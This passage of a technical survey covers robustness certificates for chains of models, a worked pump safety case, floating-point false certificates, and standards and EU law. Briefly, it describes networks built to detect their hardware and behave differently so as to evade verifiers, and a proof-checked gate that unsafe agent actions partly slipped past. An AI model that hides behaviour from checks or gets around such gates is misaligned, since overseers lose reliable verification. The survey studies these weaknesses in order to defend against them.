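These gains assume that the attack reaches at most half of the sensors. All 25 read the same photograph, so an attacker who changes its pixels can affect all of them. In a second test, which extracted share prices from news articles, Yang and colleagues perturbed all the sensors. When each sensor's confidence in its top answer could fall by 0.5, certified robust accuracy was 100% with rules and 94.7% without. But they changed the confidences directly and did not bound how much an edit to an article could change those confidences.

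### Verifying the networks and the rules together

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) turns the logical rules into additions, subtractions and multiplications and attaches these to the networks, so an ordinary verifier can propagate bounds through the whole system.

In their driving example, one network looks for a red light and a car in front, while another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule says that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the system obeys it is

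brake + accelerate · (1 − red light) · (1 − car in front).

This formula is linear in each probability, so its minimum and maximum occur at endpoints of the intervals. If the intervals are 0.6 to 0.8 for braking, 0.2 to 0.4 for accelerating, 0.5 to 0.7 for a red light and 0.7 to 0.9 for a car in front, the result is between 0.606 and 0.86. The upper limit is slightly loose because it combines a braking probability of 0.8 with an accelerating probability of 0.4, although the two must add up to 1. With n probabilities there can be 2ⁿ combinations of endpoints to check, so Manginas and colleagues use approximate bounds.

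The approximation only slightly reduced the share of cases certified in a test where the system added up handwritten digits. With five digits, the system certified 76.7% of cases, compared with 78.3% when a solver handled the arithmetic exactly.

The driving results were weaker. The system certified 82.6% of test images at an l-infinity radius of 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all these radii are smaller than one pixel step. Manginas and colleagues used ordinary training and interval bounds, and expect certified training to allow much larger radii.

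The certificate also covers only whether the two networks' outputs are consistent with the rule. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, their outputs still satisfy the formula.

### Combining a camera with other sensors

Self-driving systems often combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light and produces a point cloud. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies the robustness of such systems when the car in front is rotated or its distance changes. Either change alters both the image and the point cloud.

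They add noise to both inputs and take the median of the system's outputs. If a change moves the image by Mₓ and the point cloud by Mₚ, with noise levels σₓ and σₚ, its combined size is

√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).

The squares of the ratios add because the two noises are independent, as they do when a smoothed system reads an input twice. If the ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the combined size is 0.5. Guaranteeing that the median detection confidence stays above 0.8 after the change then requires about 69% of the noisy runs before the change to exceed 0.8, instead of half.

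A rotation of 30 degrees changes too many pixels for one such certificate. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the range into steps of 0.1 degrees, tested each step and used the formula to cover the angles between them. This assumes that the inputs change smoothly enough within a step, which they checked by experiment but did not prove. The guarantees hold with 95% confidence.

The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes that could be certified for rotations of up to 30 degrees and for distances from 10 to 15 metres. A detection counts if its confidence is at least 0.8, and a location counts if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of their combined volume.

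| System | Inputs | Rotation: detected | Rotation: located | Distance: detected | Distance: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Combining sensors improved some results and worsened others. CLOCs was the only system with certified locations over these ranges, but the camera alone had more certified detections under rotation. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, the LiDAR system located the car in every scene, while CLOCs located it in 69% of scenes and FocalsConv in none. Huang and colleagues attribute such differences to how each system combines its sensors.

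*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using attacks instead of certificates. It tested five ways of combining a camera with radar and found that even moderate changes to the camera image severely reduced performance. Changes to the radar data did less damage, partly because the systems relied mainly on the camera. In such a system, the radar adds little protection against an attack on the camera.

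## What these bounds can support in a safety claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When the system is a chain of models, composed bounds can supply part of that evidence. They address one kind of failure, in which a small change to the input alters a decision.

### A safety case for three models

Suppose an industrial pump has 16 sensors, each reading from 0 to 1. One model filters noise out of the readings, an encoder condenses them into four numbers, and a classifier chooses between "run" and "shut down". Engineers have recorded the readings for each fault on a list of known faults. For each fault, the safety case claims that the system will order a shutdown if the fault recurs, even if every sensor is slightly wrong.

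The sensor maker guarantees that no reading is off by more than 0.05. Sixteen errors of that size have an l2 length of 0.05 · √16 = 0.2, so the allowed input change is 0.2. For one of the faults, the engineers have these figures:

| Model | Gain | Margin | Product of earlier gains | Largest tolerable input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1.5 | No limit | 1 | No limit |
| Encoder | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
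| Classifier | Not needed | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 |

The filter sets no limit because it makes no decision and its gain holds for all inputs. The encoder's gain is a local bound, valid only within 0.6 of the vector it receives. The perturbation budget is the smallest figure in the last column, 0.3. This is more than 0.2, and the system orders a shutdown on the recorded readings, so it will also order one for every permitted combination of sensor errors. The engineers repeat the calculation for each fault on the list.

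The argument also needs assumptions that this arithmetic cannot check. The sensors must stay within their guarantee, and a real fault must produce the recorded readings. The gains and margins must be valid for the software that runs, and the pump must stop on command. Koomullil attaches such assumptions to each certificate and sorts them into four kinds: the proof checker's own axioms, mathematical facts not yet proved in the checker, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements by people or machine-learning models. A proof checker can confirm the budget calculation, but the figure of 0.05 needs support from an instrument test.

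### Planning before the models are connected

The engineers can use these numbers before they assemble the system, including to specify a model that does not exist yet. The classifier sets the budget, so proving the encoder's gain over a wider region would not increase it. If the classifier's margin stays at 0.9, the total gain before it must stay below 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The total is now 3, so any model added before the classifier must have a gain below 1.5. A gain of 1.4 would reduce the budget to 0.21, which is still above the required 0.2, while a gain of 1.6 would reduce it to 0.19. If the new model also makes a decision, that decision must tolerate a change of more than 3 · 0.2 = 0.6.

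If the engineers replace the classifier, they need to recompute only its margin. Replacing the filter affects both its gain and the later margins, because those margins are measured around vectors computed from the old filter's output. It is safest to recompute all the later margins, but the engineers can sometimes reuse the old ones after reducing them.

Suppose a new filter has a gain of 1.2, and its output for this fault is 0.1 away from the old filter's output. The encoder's local bound then covers a ball of radius 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 around the new vector. The encoder's output moves by at most 2 · 0.1 = 0.2, so the classifier still tolerates a change of at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The new budget is the smaller of 0.5/1.2 and 0.7/2.4, or about 0.29. Although the new filter has a lower gain, the budget the engineers can prove without recomputing the margins is slightly smaller.

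### A vacuous bound does not show that a system is fragile

If the filter's supplier could prove only that the gain is at most 150, the budget would drop from 0.3 to 0.003 and the safety case would fail, even though the pump's behavior would not change.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports a similar case for a real image classifier. A certifier that ignored rounding errors certified 46.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at an l2 radius of 0.141. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the images were not robust, which left about 20.5% undecided. A stricter certifier that allowed for worst-case rounding certified only 18.9% of the images for the same network.

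Each additional model or cautious allowance can loosen the bound without changing the system's behavior. For ResNet50, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope sampled. A failed certification leaves a safety case without the evidence it needs, but only a counterexample is evidence that the safety claim is false.

### Certified models can form an uncertified system

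Suppose the pump's classifier has a margin of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Each model still tolerates a change of more than 0.2 at its own input, so each supplier could truthfully certify its model at 0.2. But the filter and encoder together can triple a change, so a sensor error of 0.17 could reach the classifier as 0.51 and change the decision from "shut down" to "run".

Certificates for separate models combine only if norms and units match at each interface, changes stay within each margin, and each certificate covers the vector that its model actually receives. A supplier may report that a classifier is certified on 95% of the supplier's own test vectors, but the encoder that feeds it may produce vectors unlike any of them.

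The rule that selects between models needs a certificate too, since a cascade of soundly certified classifiers can issue false certificates.

### A certified system can still do harm

A certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted class. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to describing a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, and the nearest change of class may then be a return to the correct answer.

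A certified radius does not show that a prediction is correct. In an extreme case, a classifier returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. The smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.67σ, but the predictions are useless. A classifier that monitors a pump can fail less obviously. If the engineers overlooked a fault and the classifier mistakes it for normal operation, a certificate guarantees that no permitted sensor error will change that classification, so the pump will keep running.

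The chosen distance also excludes many changes that matter. Cullen and colleagues point out that limits on an lp norm are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image. In the pump, a sensor that sticks at 0 when the true reading is 0.9 causes an l2 change of 0.9, three times the budget. Swapping two cables could also cause a large change, even if every sensor is accurate.

Combining models can also create abilities that none of them has alone. Suppose one model works out where a photograph was taken and another finds who lives at an address. Together they could identify a stranger's home from a photograph. A robustness certificate for the pair would guarantee only that small changes to the photograph do not stop them from doing so.

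Published certificates can help an attacker. No adversarial example exists within the certified radius, so the attacker can search outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Certificates compared with tests of the whole system

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certification despite such limits. They regard resistance to small ℓp changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, since a model that fails on tiny changes is unlikely to withstand larger ones. They also argue that proofs end the race between attacks and defences. They acknowledge that few practitioners use certified defences and that researchers have hardly explored whether a robust model makes the larger system safe, but they cite some formal analyses of vision-based control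 systems in which more robust perception provably improved safety.

A system can also certify inputs while it is running. If the pump's software computes the budget for each live reading, it can shut the pump down or call an operator whenever the budget is 0.2 or less. This extends the stability guarantee to readings not recorded in advance. It also fits the view of Cullen and colleagues, who consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information a user can act on. Speed need not be an obstacle, because Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop.

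A test of the whole system runs the real software with its real interfaces and can check whether the answer is right. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Testing requires no gain or margin, so it also works for language models whose Lipschitz bounds are vacuous.

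One of Koomullil's experiments shows why formal checks need such tests. A language model proposed actions on files in an isolated test environment, and software allowed an action only if a proof checker confirmed that it met stated conditions. When Koomullil inserted unsafe actions, the software blocked 67% of them, more than the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden commands but short of the 95% target. The proofs were valid, but the stated conditions did not cover every unsafe action. Koomullil identified the missing conditions by examining the unsafe actions that got through.

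Tests of a whole system have a different weakness. They can show that one system did better than another without showing which stage was responsible. Han and colleagues illustrate this with two systems that write literature reviews. Writing module A scores 0.8 times the share of the required papers it receives, and module B scores 0.5 times that share. Module A is better, but its search stage finds only 20% of the papers, while B's finds 40%, so the complete systems score 0.16 and 0.20, and A appears to be worse. If both modules received half of the papers, they would score 0.40 and 0.25.

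Testing also cannot cover every permitted input, but the certificate does. If each of the pump's sensors is off by exactly 0.05 in one direction or the other, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations for each fault, and smaller errors add infinitely many more.

For the pump, a sensible safety case would use certificates for sensor errors and tests for everything else, including whether the classifier recognises faults at all. For a chain of language models, where useful gains are usually unavailable, most of the evidence has to come from testing.

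### Rounding in the running network

Most certificates apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but networks in practice use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1. A computer using 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0 because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the right answer.

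Lipschitz certifiers usually overestimate a network's sensitivity, but the excess doesn't always absorb floating-point rounding errors. Murray tested the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified, which computes with exact fractions. For each of three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found 30 false certificates, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search of the certified test images and their neighbours found no false certificates at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

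Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then changed the output layer's biases to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding removes fine detail from the neurons' outputs before the output layer cancels the addition.

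The altered classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found an image within that radius that the running network classified differently. Similar alterations produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier (7.9% of its certificates). The search could have missed other false certificates.

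A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead bounds the rounding error separately. Let m be the computed gap between two class scores, L a bound on how fast the exact gap can change, and ε the radius. Rounding may have made m too large by up to E₁, and it may reduce the computed gap at a nearby input by up to E₂. The winning class stays ahead throughout the radius if

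m > L · ε + E₁ + E₂.

The bound E₂ has to hold for every input within the radius, and the certifier must also rule out overflow. The table gives certified robust accuracy for 32-bit networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the actual errors. This measurement tightens the bounds.

| Test set | l2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | Using measurements |
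|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The allowance cost little except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the certified radius. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing.

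Bound propagation can lose even more certified accuracy when it accounts for rounding. In ERAN, accounting for only part of the 32-bit rounding reduced certified robust accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 network from 41.3% to 3.0%. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

Szász and colleagues show that a network's designer can also use the difference between exact arithmetic and the computation a machine actually performs to hide deliberate misbehaviour. They built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as its numerical precision or the order in which it adds numbers, and behave differently depending on what they detect. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' actual outputs correctly. Parallel hardware may change the order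 of addition from one run to the next, and Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound under such conditions. Murray's guarantee requires standard rounding rules, so it does not cover hardware or software that departs from them.

In a chain, each model's rounding error uses up part of the next model's margin. If rounding can move the vector that reaches the pump's classifier by up to 0.01 for both the original and the altered readings, the two computed vectors could be up to 0.02 further apart than the gains allow. The budget then falls from 0.9/3, or 0.3, to 0.88/3, or about 0.293, before any allowance for rounding inside the classifier.

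### Errors in the certifier

A certifier's own rounding can also make it issue false certificates. Besides programming errors in an earlier certifier, Tobler and colleagues found that rounding made it compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with very small weights. Their own certifier uses exact fractions, which rule this out. Murray's false certificates did not reveal a bug in that certifier's verified code, because the proof concerned a network that computes exactly, unlike the networks that were run.

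Exact fractions are also slow. Computing the spectral norms for the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours, compared with 19.5 seconds for Murray's method. That method uses 64-bit arithmetic, tracks its rounding errors, and never returns a value below the true norm. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. Its basic calculations reproduced the verified certifier's results on three networks.

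A developer can therefore choose verified certifier code that ignores the network's rounding, or unverified code that implements a verified theory of that rounding. Neither option gives a proof that covers both the network's actual arithmetic and the certifier's code. A safety case should state which certifier produced each gain and margin, and for which arithmetic the result is valid.

### What standards and EU law require

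*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, Part 2 (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), explains how to prove robustness properties with formal methods. It defines four kinds of property: whether an output stays the same (stability), how much it varies (sensitivity), which inputs affect it most (relevance), and whether a system that acts repeatedly in an environment can enter certain states (reachability).

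A stability criterion must hold throughout a stated domain, not just for a set of examples. The developer must specify the domain and the possible outputs, and must know the expected answer in advance. The pump's safety case fits this pattern, and its domain consists of each recorded fault with its permitted sensor errors. According to the standard, a guarantee around one test input does not extend to others.

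None of the standard's clause headings concerns combining guarantees for several networks. Reachability is the closest, because it covers a network and its environment over many steps. It can express requirements such as keeping two aircraft from colliding, which can't be expressed as a limit on the output for a single input.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must be as resilient as possible to faults within the system or its environment, including faults arising from interaction with other systems. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not require a mathematical certificate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte,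 Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Article 15's reference to other systems is relevant to chains of models, but the article gives no rule for deriving a system's robustness from that of its parts. It also mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness. A backup model can keep a service running when another model fails, but it can invalidate a certificate if nobody has certified the switch between them.

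These requirements do not apply yet. Those for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, part of an online edition of the Act, gives the same two dates for that article.

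High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for use by public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
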